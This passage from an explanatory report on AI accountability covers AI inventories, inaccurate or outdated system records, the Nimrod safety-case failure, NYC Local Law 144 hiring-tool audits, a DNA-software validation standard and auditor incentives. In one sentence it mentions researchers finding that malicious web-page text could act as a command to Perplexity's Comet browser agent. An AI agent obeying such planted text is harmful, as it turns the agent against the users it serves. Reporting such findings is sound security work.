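If the lender has 300 software suppliers and an auditor needs twenty minutes to find out whether each one's product contains AI, the search takes 100 hours. New features will make parts of the result outdated within months. Registration also takes up developers' time. One Dutch organisation complained to the Algemene Rekenkamer that its developers spent so much time on accountability tasks that the effect could be paralysing.

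The complaint is reasonable if the register has to include every spell-checker. The lender could start with decisions that seriously affect people, such as granting loans and hiring staff, and ask what software it uses at each step. This would miss some AI, but probably less of the AI that influences those decisions.

Software can do some of the searching. Martin Woodward, the global responsible AI officer at the staffing company Randstad, told LaCasse that an organisation can't simply send a crawler through its services to report where there is AI, because the term covers potentially hundreds of different systems. Bandara and colleagues propose a narrower search, using software that reads the logs of calls to language models, which engineering teams often already collect through monitoring services, and automatically registers any system it does not recognise. This should work well for programs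 that engineers have connected to such a service, but it would not find a chatbot that a salesperson opens in a browser.

Discovery also involves monitoring employees. Network logs can record who used which service and when, and the text employees type into a chatbot may include customers' finances or the employees' own health problems. Bandara and colleagues would limit the intrusion by giving the discovery software temporary, read-only access to settings and other technical data, but not to source code, prompts or the personal data they contain.

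Using only technical data protects privacy but limits what an auditor can learn. The data might show that a program calls a language model 4,000 times a day, but not whether it answers questions about the canteen menu or turns down loan applicants. The auditor would have to ask the team that runs it.

Closer monitoring could also drive staff to use their own phones, which the company's logs don't cover. John Bowman, a privacy adviser who used to work at IBM, described to LaCasse an alternative in which employees can use publicly available AI tools, but only inside a secure environment the company controls. Staff then have less reason to hide what they use, and the company can see which tools belong in the register.

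## Records that do not match the running system

Once the lender's auditors find the marketing department's chatbot, the lender can add it to the register, but reviewers will learn little about it unless someone writes an accurate record. In the worked example, m, the chance that a registered faulty system's record shows the fault, was 0.5. If m were 0.1, a clean review would lower the chance of a fault only from 20% to 18.8%.

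### What a full record contains

The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists the nine items that the EU's AI Act requires in the record of a high-risk system, such as a model that assesses creditworthiness. The table gives the main requirements and what they might mean for the lender's chatbot. The chatbot combines a supplier's language model, a prompt (standing instructions that the model receives with every question) and a folder of product documents that it searches for answers.

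| Part of the record | What Annex IV requires | What the chatbot's record might contain |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Intended use, provider, version and its relation to earlier versions | Answers questions about loans but does not judge applications |
| Design | General logic, key choices and assumptions, third-party models and tools | The supplier's model, marketing's prompt and the reasons for its wording |
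| Data | Origin, selection, labelling and cleaning | The supplier's summary of its training data, and a dated list of the documents in the folder |
| Tests | Test data, metrics, possible discriminatory effects, signed and dated reports | Results on 200 real customer questions, separately for each language |
| Limits | Accuracy for particular groups, foreseeable unintended outcomes, necessary human oversight | Unreliable on joint loans, so staff read a sample of those conversations |
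| Changes | Relevant changes over the system's life | Every new model version, prompt edit and document |

Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 11* page, the provider must draw up this file before selling the system or putting it into service, and must keep it up to date. Smaller companies may use a simplified form. An amending regulation postponed the duties for high-risk systems. It entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. Garrigues, another law firm, gives the new dates as December 2, 2027, for uses such as employment and education, and August 2, 2028, for AI inside regulated products. Credit scoring is in the first group, so the supplier of the lender's loan model does not have to hold such a file yet. The chatbot may never count as high-risk. Annex IV is still a good checklist for both systems, though a company can fill in every item with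 incorrect text.

### Records written late or not at all

Some records are never created. Verma, Padh and Thelisson explain in *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) that developers often work on several projects at once, and that the industry tends to regard documentation as time-consuming, optional and unnecessary. At the lender, nobody in marketing lists the documents in the chatbot's folder. One of them is last year's fee schedule, so the chatbot quotes an early-repayment fee that has since gone up. An auditor with a dated list could have spotted the old schedule quickly.

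A missing record is at least easy to notice, but when an auditor asks for one, someone usually writes it in a hurry. For example, a marketing manager might describe a chatbot's tests from memory a week before the audit because the colleague who kept the notes has left. The manager remembers that the trial went well but forgets two testers' complaints that the chatbot had told self-employed people not to apply. Although the manager wrote the record in good faith, it makes the fault harder to find than if there were no record.

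Engineers and officials also wrote a record for the Nimrod, a British reconnaissance aircraft, long after it was designed. On September 2, 2006, fuel met a hot duct in Nimrod XV230 over Afghanistan, and the fire killed all 14 people on board. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), an independent inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave, examined why nobody had dealt with the danger. The design flaws dated from about 1969, 1979 and 1989. In September 2002, new regulations required military aircraft to have a safety case, a file that identifies and assesses the hazards that could cause a catastrophe and sets out how to control them.

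BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases of the Nimrod's safety case, and a Ministry of Defence team carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reprints the review's executive summary, which describes how the work became a "tickbox" exercise. Those involved widely assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years.

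BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". The fire hazard from the hot duct, number H73, was in both groups. At handover meetings in 2004, the company gave the impression that it had completed the task and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left unresolved. The ministry's team failed to read the reports carefully, and QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of them. The ministry's team later classed H73 as "Tolerable".

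Until then, a careful reader of the file could have seen that nobody had properly assessed H73. In the formula's terms, the record showed the problem but detection failed. The new label hid the gap, giving even a careful reader less reason to stop at H73. Concealing open hazards and signing for unread reports go further than compliance theatre, which requires no deceit. However, those involved seem to have sincerely believed that the aircraft was safe anyway, and the review treats that belief as fatal to the whole process.

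In a speech to engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled that none of the operators or engineers at the Nimrod's base, who knew the aircraft best, had helped to write its safety case, and that very few knew it existed. He called the result "paper safety". He also agreed with two University of York researchers that it is counterproductive to reconstruct, years later, the safety case that designers should have written at the time. The researchers recommended looking for the hazards of the system as it is now.

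The review concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss of XV230. It made this judgment with hindsight, but there had been warnings. In November 2004, a duct of the same kind ruptured on another Nimrod.

### Templates and generated text

Templates save time and cover questions people might forget, but they also carry over sentences that are true only of another system. The lender's marketing manager bases the chatbot's record on the loan model's and leaves in the statement that a loan officer checks every result before the customer hears of it. Nobody checks the chatbot's answers, so its mistakes go straight to customers, but an auditor looking for human oversight finds it described in the record.

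The EU AI Act Compliance Pack Generator's *Article 11* page advertises a service that uses Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, to turn a company's details of its system into technical documentation, instructions for use and a declaration of conformity. These are delivered as formatted PDFs, with a review label on each section. The seller argues that collecting the inputs will reveal what a company doesn't know about its own system. That is useful if the company then finds the missing information, but a model can also produce a plausible paragraph from a vague input.

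A language model that works only from documents cannot check them against the running system. The manual for a lender's chatbot describes a default setting that deletes conversations after 30 days, but someone at the lender switched it off to study what customers ask. The record the model generates from the manual lists a 30-day retention period, while the lender stores the conversations, including customers' incomes and debts, indefinitely.

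Generated records can also repeat developers' omissions. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) cites interviews with developers who were selective about the ethical issues they documented. A model card (a short standard description of an AI model) generated from those developers' notes would probably be more fluent but leave out the same issues. A model with access to the system's settings and logs could do much better, and might check more of them against the documents than a person would have time for.

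### What suppliers leave out

The lender depends on its supplier for much of the chatbot's record. The supplier reports that its model answers 95% of customers' questions correctly, but doesn't disclose that all the test questions were in English. A fifth of the lender's customers write in Polish and get wrong answers far more often. The lender copies the 95% into its own record, where it appears to be the accuracy rate for the lender's own customers.

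*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers of large AI models on 100 indicators of what they disclose. The average was about 41, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Part of the fall reflects a harder test. According to the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the researchers changed the indicators, made several of them stricter and scored four companies for the first time. But some companies did disclose less. AI21 Labs, one of the top three, disclosed in 2024 how much computing power and energy it used for training, but did not in 2025.

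Most of the developers published many test results. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests, although a model that has already seen the questions can score well without being able to answer new ones. Few outsiders publish results that could be used to check the developers' scores. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) examined 49,865 pairings of a model with a benchmark (a standard test) and found that only one party had reported results for 98.2% of them. For 180 pairings, both the developer and an outsider had published a score. On average, the outsiders provided 16.6% of the basic details needed to repeat the test, and the developers provided 0.0%.

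The pattern extends to less prominent models. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) analysed 100 model cards on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Over 90% included the model's architecture, computing requirements and evaluation metrics, but over 80% contained nothing on interpretability, or how people can understand the model's workings. The performance figures that suppliers publish may also not hold for customers. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) cites earlier research that found a significant gap between the performance providers claimed and what independent users obtained.

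Safety documents for AI agents often describe only the underlying model. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 prominent agents as they stood at the end of 2025. It checked eight kinds of safety information for each agent and found nothing public for 135 of the 240 entries. It found no internal safety test results for 25 of the agents, and only four had a safety document about the agent itself rather than the model. An agent's behaviour also depends on its tools, memory and rules, so a company that buys an agent and files the model's safety report has documented only one component of the system it runs.

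One of the 30 was Comet, a browser agent from Perplexity. Staufer and colleagues found no published safety evaluation of it, and in 2025 outside security researchers discovered several weaknesses, including one that allowed malicious text on a web page to act as a command. The index covers public information and its researchers ran no tests of their own, so Perplexity may have tested Comet without publishing the results. Staufer and colleagues gave the companies four weeks to correct their entries. Fewer than a quarter replied, and only four made substantive comments.

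The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes both summaries of the medical devices it clears and a database of recalls, which allows a rough check on whether gaps in public records go with faults. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025) read the summaries of 691 AI devices for *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*. Of these summaries, 46.7% lacked a study design, 91.3% lacked an assessment of bias and 95.5% lacked a demographic description of the people studied. After 2021, the share of devices with an assessment of bias rose from 2.5% to 19.3%, but the share with results of a safety assessment fell from 36.8% to 13.4%. In Japan, the *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* found that none of 20 products came with complete demographic information on the cases in their performance studies. For 16 of them, the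 manufacturer gave only the number of cases.

A public summary contains only part of the file that the regulator saw, so some of the missing tests may have been done. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared the public documents of 903 devices with later recalls. Of the devices with a clinical performance study, 2.6% had a recall, compared with 7.8% of those without a study and 7.2% of those where the information was missing. Readers should therefore not take missing information as a sign that all is well.

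The evidence is thin because only 43 of the devices were recalled. After adjusting for other differences between devices, such as whether a product included hardware, Ren and colleagues estimated that devices with missing information had 1.39 times the recall risk of devices with a study. The plausible range was 0.84 to 3.52, so there may be no effect.

Longer summaries would not necessarily help. In *The fairness paradox in public regulatory summaries*, Lui and Wang (2026) suggest that these documents can be full of technical and procedural detail and still give readers few ways to assess a device. They offer this as a hypothesis for others to test.

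### Records overtaken by changes

Suppose the lender corrects all these mistakes and has an accurate record of its chatbot. Two months later, marketing edits the prompt to make the chatbot sound more encouraging, and it stops mentioning late payment charges. The model hasn't changed, so nobody thinks to revise the record.

*Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) describes similar changes in a real company's chatbot, which gives advice in a regulated field and answers 12,000 questions a day. Lawyers and engineers audited it by hand against the AI Act's requirements and confirmed eight problems. The company already had a FactSheet, a standard description of an AI system in a format IBM devised. It covered the chatbot's architecture, intended use and performance at launch, but flagged none of the eight problems.

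Over six weeks, the company three times rebuilt the collection of documents that the chatbot searches. The rate of hallucinations (false or invented answers) on a fixed set of 500 questions rose from 3.2% to 7.1%, but nobody updated the FactSheet. Staff also edited the prompt template three times over eight weeks. The company's software kept a history of the edits, but none led to a compliance review. The AI Act requires a new conformity assessment only for a "substantial modification", and Paul and Nandy argue that changes like these do not clearly qualify.

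The second system in the study writes 3,500 marketing items a day. A manual audit found four problems, none of which were flagged in the system's model card. For example, the card correctly described the system as generative, but the system's texts lacked the machine-readable label that the act requires. Its safety filter blocked 99.2% of openly harmful outputs but let through 34% of subtly misleading claims. A record that gave only the 99.2% figure would be true, and most readers would find it reassuring.

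The count of twelve problems out of twelve makes the documents look worse than they were. The researchers point out that FactSheets and model cards are meant to describe a system, not to enforce rules. Several of the problems were omissions, such as a missing bias test, that someone might have noticed by comparing the FactSheet with Annex IV. But reading the FactSheet would not have revealed the rise in hallucinations, because it gave only the performance at launch. The study covers just two systems, and what counts as a failure depends on how the researchers interpret the act.

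Paul and Nandy were also evaluating their own product, a set of 43 automatic checks that run before, during and after each release. One check compares the chatbot's current documents with those at the last assessment and requires a new assessment if they differ. The checks found the same twelve problems as the manual audits. They also cut the work for the chatbot from 72 hours to 18, including 14 hours that people spent reviewing the failures. Because the resulting record comes from the running system, it is less likely to become outdated, but Paul and Nandy warn that a pass covers only what someone has written a check for.

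### When documentation helps

Despite his findings, Haddon-Cave called safety cases "invaluable" and recommended that the ministry keep them. He wanted them to be short and written in-house with the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. He also wanted to rename them "Risk Cases", because a writer who sets out to prove that something is safe tends to conclude that it is. He cited the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, where senior executives said they had been surprised by how valuable their employees' contributions to safety cases were.

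Writing a record before a launch or a change helps because it forces people to make decisions they could otherwise put off. If the marketing team had to describe the chatbot's limits before launch, someone would have to decide, while the prompt was still easy to change, whether it may tell customers that they don't qualify for a loan. The team loses most of this benefit if a consultant or a language model writes the record for them, or if they write it after the decision. This claim rests on the experience of engineers and investigators, and the benefit would be hard to measure.

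Records also help a court or an investigator establish who knew what after something has gone wrong. The Nimrod inquiry held eight people at BAE Systems, the ministry's team and QinetiQ primarily responsible for their organisations' failures over the safety case, presumably in part because the reports and sign-offs had survived. A record can serve this purpose even if nobody read it at the time, but it must preserve dates, signatures and old versions, so a file that staff overwrite with each update is of little use to a customer who sues over an answer from two years ago.

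Automatic logs often serve this purpose better than prose. The company in Paul and Nandy's study could show when it made each prompt edit, but did not log the setting that controls how much the chatbot's answers vary. Two customers could ask the same question and get contradictory advice, and nobody could later work out why. But logs rarely contain the reasons for a decision, so someone still has to write those down.

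The prospect of a lawsuit can improve a record or make it worse. A marketing manager who expects a court to read the file on a chatbot has a good reason to test the chatbot before signing, but also a reason to leave out its two testers' complaints.

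## Audits that satisfy the rules and miss the fault

An auditor who runs only the tests that the rules require can miss a serious fault, even with a complete register and honest records. The rules set a minimum for the formula's detection rate, and for some faults that minimum is zero. Researchers have compared real audits with two sets of rules, a New York City law on hiring software and an American standard for software that analyses DNA.

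### What Local Law 144 requires

The New York City Council passed Local Law 144 in 2021, and it took effect in July 2023. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), it made New York the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. The law applies to "automated employment decision tools", such as a program that scores CVs. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool.

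The auditor compares how the tool treats applicants by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The law doesn't require comparisons by age, disability or pregnancy. A tool that rejects older people at twice the rate of younger ones can therefore go through a compliant audit without anyone measuring the difference.

The *selection rate* is the share of a group's applicants whom the tool moves forward. The *impact ratio* is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 0.40 / 0.50, or 0.8. Under the *four-fifths rule*, US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring process disadvantages a group. The rule is a rough guide rather than the legal test for discrimination. Local Law 144 doesn't adopt it, so an employer with a ratio of 0.3 satisfies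 that law by publishing the figure, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

When a tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scored above the median of the whole sample. Suppose that 100 men and 100 women apply and that 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is a perfect 1.0. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and 16 of those are men, women's chance of an interview is a quarter of men's.

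Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argued in *Local Law 144*, before the law took effect, that the median test cannot reliably detect bias. They made the same objection to an earlier draft, which compared groups' average scores. They worked at Holistic AI, which became one of the most frequent auditors under the law. Auditors may know that a required test is weak and still have to run it. They can add better tests, but their clients have no legal reason to pay for them.

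The rules also leave basic questions to the auditor. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that the rules don't specify whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole hiring decision. The rules also don't specify how the auditor gets access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it. A tool might select men and women equally while recruiters use its scores mainly to reject women, and an audit of the tool alone would miss this.

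### What the published audits contain

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. This took hundreds of hours because they knew of no public list kept by the city. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool and, where the report named it, one type of job.

Three-quarters of the reports used data on real applicants. Another 16% used "test data", which the rules allow when there are too few real applicants for a statistically significant audit. In some of these, the auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function. Random scores favour no group, so the impact ratios will usually be close to 1 however the tool treats real people. Such an audit is probatively blind in Rae and Alexander's sense, because it could not reveal any bias in the tool.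 In other audits, the test data produced exactly equal selection rates for every group.

Real data can mislead too, because auditors may pool applicants from several employers that use the same tool. Suppose a retailer's tool selects 450 of 900 men and 450 of 900 women. A lender uses the same tool with a different cut-off score, and it selects 50 of 100 men but only 20 of 100 women. The lender's own impact ratio is 0.40. The pooled totals are 500 of 1,000 men and 470 of 1,000 women, so the lender can publish a ratio of 0.94.

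Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell how much of the data in a report came from the employer that posted it. Reports on HireVue tools posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington seemed to include results from the same underlying analyses. This may be legal, but a reader could mistake the shared results for four separate analyses. Combining results for different jobs can also hide differences. Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, reported on a Stanford study that found hiring tools can pass bias audits while discriminating by race and role.

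Many reports also lacked basic facts. Gerchick and colleagues could not identify the job in 62% of the audits. In 86%, they could not identify the date when the employer first used the tool, although the law requires that date. Without a version number, they often couldn't tell whether a change in the ratios between 2023 and 2024 came from a different tool or different applicants.

Auditors may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The rule has a sound statistical reason, since one extra hire can double the selection rate of a tiny group. But Wright and colleagues found that the reports they studied omitted 20% of impact ratios under it, mostly for Indigenous groups, so the audits contain the least information about some of the people employers have rarely hired.

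### Applicants whose sex or race is unknown

In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the sex or race of some applicants. The auditor must report how many such applicants there were but leaves them out of the impact ratios. In several audits, these applicants far outnumbered those whose details the auditor had.

Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much these people could change the results. Take a group with n known applicants, of whom the tool selected s, and suppose that x other applicants are of unknown sex. If all x belonged to this group, its selection rate would lie between two limits:

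s / (n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) / (n + x)

The selection rate is at its lower limit if the tool rejected all x applicants, and at its upper limit if it selected them all. Dividing each limit by the selection rate of the most selected group gives bounds on the impact ratio.

Suppose that a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, and that another 60 applicants did not state their sex. The published ratio leaves out those 60 and is 0.45 / 0.50, or 0.90, which is above four-fifths. Now suppose all 60 were women. If the tool rejected them all, women's selection rate would be 45 / 160, or 28%, and the ratio would be 0.56. If it selected them all, women's rate would be 105 / 160, or 66%, and the ratio would be 1.31. Men would then be at a disadvantage, with a selection rate 0.76 times that of women. The ratio of women's rate to men's would be below 0.8 unless the tool had selected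 at least 19 of the 60.

Using this method, Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of impact ratios could be below 0.8. They accept that all the missing applicants are unlikely to come from one group. When they instead assumed that the missing applicants were divided among the groups in the same proportions as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%. In the example, 30 of the 60 missing applicants would then be women. With men's selection rate still at 50%, the women's ratio would lie between 0.69 and 1.15.

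The truth may lie between the two assumptions, since earlier research suggests that people who withhold their details differ from those who give them. The percentages measure how often a published ratio cannot rule out a breach of the four-fifths rule, not how many tools discriminate.

Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors publish these bounds, along with the selection rate of the applicants who gave no details. That rate can help, but not always. If the tool selected 30 of the 60, those 60 applicants cannot all have been rejected women, but the ratio could still be 0.56. This would happen if the 30 selected were all men and the 30 rejected were all women, because the tool would then have selected 45 of 130 women and 80 of 130 men. Auditors could determine the actual ratio only by finding out the applicants' sex.

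### Employers that decide whether the law applies

The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human decisions. Under the city's rules, a tool meets this test if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's.

Suppose two employers buy the same tool and both give its score 40% of the weight in a hiring decision. The first gives the interview 35% and references 25%, so it needs an audit. The second gives the interview 45% and never lets the score overrule a recruiter, so it doesn't need one. Fisher Phillips, an employment law firm, explains that employers can "properly note" that the law doesn't cover them if human managers play the predominant role. It was writing about proposed state bills that would close this gap.

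In October and November 2023, 155 students working with Wright and colleagues searched the websites of 391 employers as if they were looking for a job. They spent up to half an hour on each site and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The missing reports don't prove that 95% of the employers broke the law. An employer without a report may not use the kind of tool the law covers, may have decided that its tool falls outside the law, or may never have heard of the law. It may also be waiting for an auditor, have hidden an unfavourable audit, or have posted the report where the students didn't find it.

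Wright and colleagues use the term *null compliance* for cases where outsiders who find no audit cannot tell whether an employer has broken the law, because they don't know whether the law applies. The employer may be complying fully. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another employer in the sample posted an audit but added a long disclaimer that its tool was not the kind the law covers.

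The sample was mostly companies that hire Cornell University graduates, and the law was only four months old. But the later search by Gerchick and colleagues found audits for only about 2% of the 500 largest US companies. An industry report found that over 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. Such software often, but not always, includes automated scoring or ranking, so the gap is ambiguous in the same way.

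Employers also have a reason to publish only good results. A single continuing violation costs up to $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while a discrimination lawsuit can cost much more. Wright and colleagues suggest that lawyers may therefore advise a client to keep a bad audit private and risk the fine. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. In the auditors' experience, many and perhaps most tools on the market fall below the four-fifths threshold.

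Selective publication could make low ratios look much rarer than they are. Suppose 100 employers commission audits and 40 get a ratio below 0.8. If a tenth of those 40 publish, and half of the other 60 do, the public sees 34 audits, of which only four, or 12%, show a low ratio.

In the reports that Wright and colleagues collected, only nine of 386 ratios were below 0.8. They consider this consistent with selective publication but cannot prove it. One employer had taken down an audit with two low ratios before the study began, but it may have stopped using the tool. In the larger collection by Gerchick and colleagues, 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. The two figures differ less than they seem to, because the second counts audits, and a single low ratio among a dozen or more is enough for an audit to be counted. Still, employers evidently do publish some unfavourable results.

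Even then, the law doesn't require an employer to investigate a low ratio, change the tool or stop using it. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the duty to audit and publish, while a separate commission enforces the city's laws against discrimination. In 2025 Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under Local Law 144. WilmerHale, in *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), told its clients to expect more aggressive enforcement from the department generally, as its funding and staff have grown. Stricter enforcement could make more employers publish, but not those that have lawfully arranged their hiring to stay outside the definition.

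### A DNA standard that lets laboratories "consider" and "address"

Unlike Local Law 144, which prescribes a calculation, ASB 018 often specifies only a topic. A board of the American Academy of Forensic Sciences published this standard in 2020 for software that helps crime laboratories interpret mixtures of several people's DNA, such as those swabbed from a door handle. An analyst estimates how many people contributed to the sample and enters that number. The software then calculates a likelihood ratio, which compares the probability of the DNA result if the suspect contributed with its probability if an unknown person contributed instead.

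Each laboratory must test the software before using it in real cases, partly to find out which kinds of sample it can handle. Forensic scientists call this internal validation. In two cases, federal judges excluded the software's results because the samples lay outside the range the laboratory's own validation had established. In another case, *United States v. Anderson*, the court counted the software's compliance with such standards in favour of admitting the evidence.

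For *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, Angela Jin and colleagues studied five validation reports from four American laboratories, all on a program called STRmix. They listed each clause of ASB 018 containing the word "shall" and, where the meaning was unclear, worked out the least a laboratory could do to satisfy it. On that reading, all five reports complied, though none set a limit on the kinds of sample for which the laboratory would use the software.

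| Wording in ASB 018 | The least that would satisfy it | What happened in the audits |
|---|---|---|
| "Consider" the effect of a wrong number of contributors | Change the number and see whether the result goes up or down | Two laboratories used the true number in their main tests |
| "Address" accuracy, sensitivity, specificity and precision | Test each one somewhere, with no pass mark | Maryland missed up to 16% of true contributors and called the performance "as expected" |
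| Perform "sufficient" studies | Test two samples that differ in one respect | No report discussed whether its samples were sufficient |
| Base the evaluation on the "intended application" | State that the samples were appropriate | No laboratory specified the range of samples it intended to analyse |
| Validation determines "limitations" | Nothing, because no clause requires the laboratory to state any | No report restricted use by type of sample |

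The first row shows that a clause can name the right danger without requiring anyone to measure it. In a 2021 validation by New York City's medical examiner, analysts underestimated the number of contributors in 25 of 40 five-person samples. In several of these, the software's results wrongly favored the conclusion that a contributor's DNA was absent. Laboratories in Palm Beach and Maryland gave the software the true number when they tested how well it told contributors from non-contributors, so those tests excluded the effect of analysts' counting errors. ASB 018 permits this because separate clauses cover the software's performance and the analyst's inputs, and none requires a laboratory to test them together.

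The word "address" causes a similar problem because it does not require a laboratory to decide in advance what would count as failure. When the software wrongly implicated people, one of the medical examiner's reports stated that this was "not a failure of STRmix", and another called such errors "not unexpected". That may be good science, since some errors are predictable, such as false matches between relatives, who share much of their DNA. But predictable errors are a strong reason to restrict the software's use, and the reports set no such restriction.

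The laboratories relied on their analysts instead. One of the medical examiner's reports claimed that trained analysts would recognise and correct certain errors, but the laboratory hadn't tested whether they could. Colorado's report advised analysts to "exhibit caution" after several false negatives. Some reports set a range of weak results that the laboratory would call inconclusive, but this doesn't protect a defendant when the software produces a strong result that is wrong.

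Three of the five reports were older than ASB 018, and only Maryland's claimed to comply with it, so the reports don't show laboratories exploiting loopholes. Jin and colleagues conclude instead that laboratories could have met the standard without changing much. Such a standard can endorse existing practice without improving it.

The study's method favours that conclusion, because the researchers always chose the most permissive reading, and a real accreditor might be stricter. They could find only five of the roughly 100 reports they estimated exist. All five concerned the same program, and laboratories often use a template from its developer. Two of the five researchers also frequently testify as expert witnesses about this kind of evidence. But anyone can check the main finding by reading the standard to see whether it contains a duty to set limits.

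Vague wording has a legitimate purpose. A laboratory that never handles five-person mixtures shouldn't have to test 40 of them, and a fixed error limit might suit one kind of sample but not another. Jin and colleagues argue that a standard can leave such choices to the laboratory if it requires the laboratory to write them down. A stricter clause might require a laboratory to list the kinds of sample it intends to analyse, set a maximum error rate for each before testing, and have its own analysts estimate the number of contributors. The clause could then forbid the laboratory to use the software on any kind of sample whose error rate exceeded the maximum. The laboratory would still make its own choices, but a judge could check whether it had met the limits it set.

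### Whether a weak audit is better than none

Despite their findings, Wright and colleagues conclude that Local Law 144 is making early progress. They expect it to work mainly by making employers pause to measure what their tools do and ask whether they need them. One employer told them that it used automated tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York. That is weak evidence of a benefit. Applicants gain nothing when an employer drops a biased tool if the recruiters who take over are more biased, and the law doesn't require anyone to measure the recruiters' bias.

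A better defence of the law is the data it has made public. Gerchick and colleagues could calculate their bounds only because auditors must publish the number of applicants they left out. The most damaging evidence against the audits is in the audits, and legislators elsewhere can learn from it. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) uses published audits to draw lessons about data, the choice of groups and measures of bias for other cities and states. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino work for Eticas, which built software for these audits, so they have a commercial interest in more such laws.

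Auditors can also do more than the law requires. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* describes audits under Local Law 144 that add checks of governance and risk assessment to the required comparison of groups, because the numbers alone may not show the effects of bias.

Weak audits may make people stop looking for faults. *Fairness Audits as Theater*, a 2026 essay from ICLR Blogposts, argues that an audit gives a company legal protection and a reason to dismiss further questions, even if nobody has to fix the bias it finds. Regulators may conclude that no more investigation is needed, and the people the system harms may be too tired to press for it.

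Some claims about Local Law 144 fit this description. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured that its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", but Gerchick and colleagues found no applicant numbers in the public version. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even where the race or sex of the vast majority of applicants was unknown, and the researchers found no published audit in which it had failed a tool. When the law took effect, journalists wrote that companies would have to prove that their software "isn't sexist or racist", which the law has never required.

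These examples show that audits can produce false assurance, but not that applicants would be better off without audits. The biased systems that the essay describes stayed in use after audits, but they might have done so without audits. Nobody has measured whether an employer with a published audit faces fewer complaints or lawsuits than a similar employer without one. Wright and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot know whether the law has reduced discrimination because of null compliance.

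The defence is strongest where outsiders can check the result. A researcher who reads "0.90, with 60 applicants of unknown sex" can work out that the true ratio might be 0.56, however the employer describes the result. A judge who is told only that a laboratory complied with ASB 018 can't make that kind of check, and may treat compliance as a reason to trust the evidence. A weak rule is more dangerous in court because it may help send a defendant to prison.

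Calling a law a first step implies that another will follow. Gerchick and colleagues propose that employers file each audit with the regulator before using a tool, that the regulator publish all audits in one place, and that auditors test the cut-off scores employers actually use. These changes would require money and political agreement, but publishing the bounds for missing data would not, since an auditor can calculate them in minutes from numbers already in the file.

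## Who chooses and pays the auditor

Employers choose and pay the auditors of their hiring tools, and AI developers negotiate terms with the outsiders who examine their models. An auditor who publishes the bounds for missing data makes the client's results look less certain, and the client can hire someone else next year. These arrangements can lower the formula's detection rate even if no auditor lies.

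### How clients influence audits

Suppose the lender's loan model has a serious fault that any competent auditor has a 90% chance of finding. The lender asks three auditors for a trial review and hires one who finds nothing. The audit then reveals the fault only if all three find it. If they work independently, that happens about 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Shopping for an auditor has cut the detection rate from 90% to 73%, although all three auditors were honest.

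Few companies would pay for three reviews, but they don't need to if they know which auditors are lenient. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) explains that an audit firm in such a market gains from a reputation for leniency. The firm can also charge less than its rivals by skipping measurements, which serve no purpose if both sides already know what the report will conclude.

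An auditor who has already been hired may still fear losing the contract. The lender's auditor calculates an impact ratio of 0.79 for women, just below the four-fifths threshold. The lender points out that some of the women withdrew their applications, and that the ratio without them is 0.81. Both calculations are defensible, but only the second is likely to please the lender before the contract comes up for renewal. Credit ratings provide some evidence of this pressure. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake.

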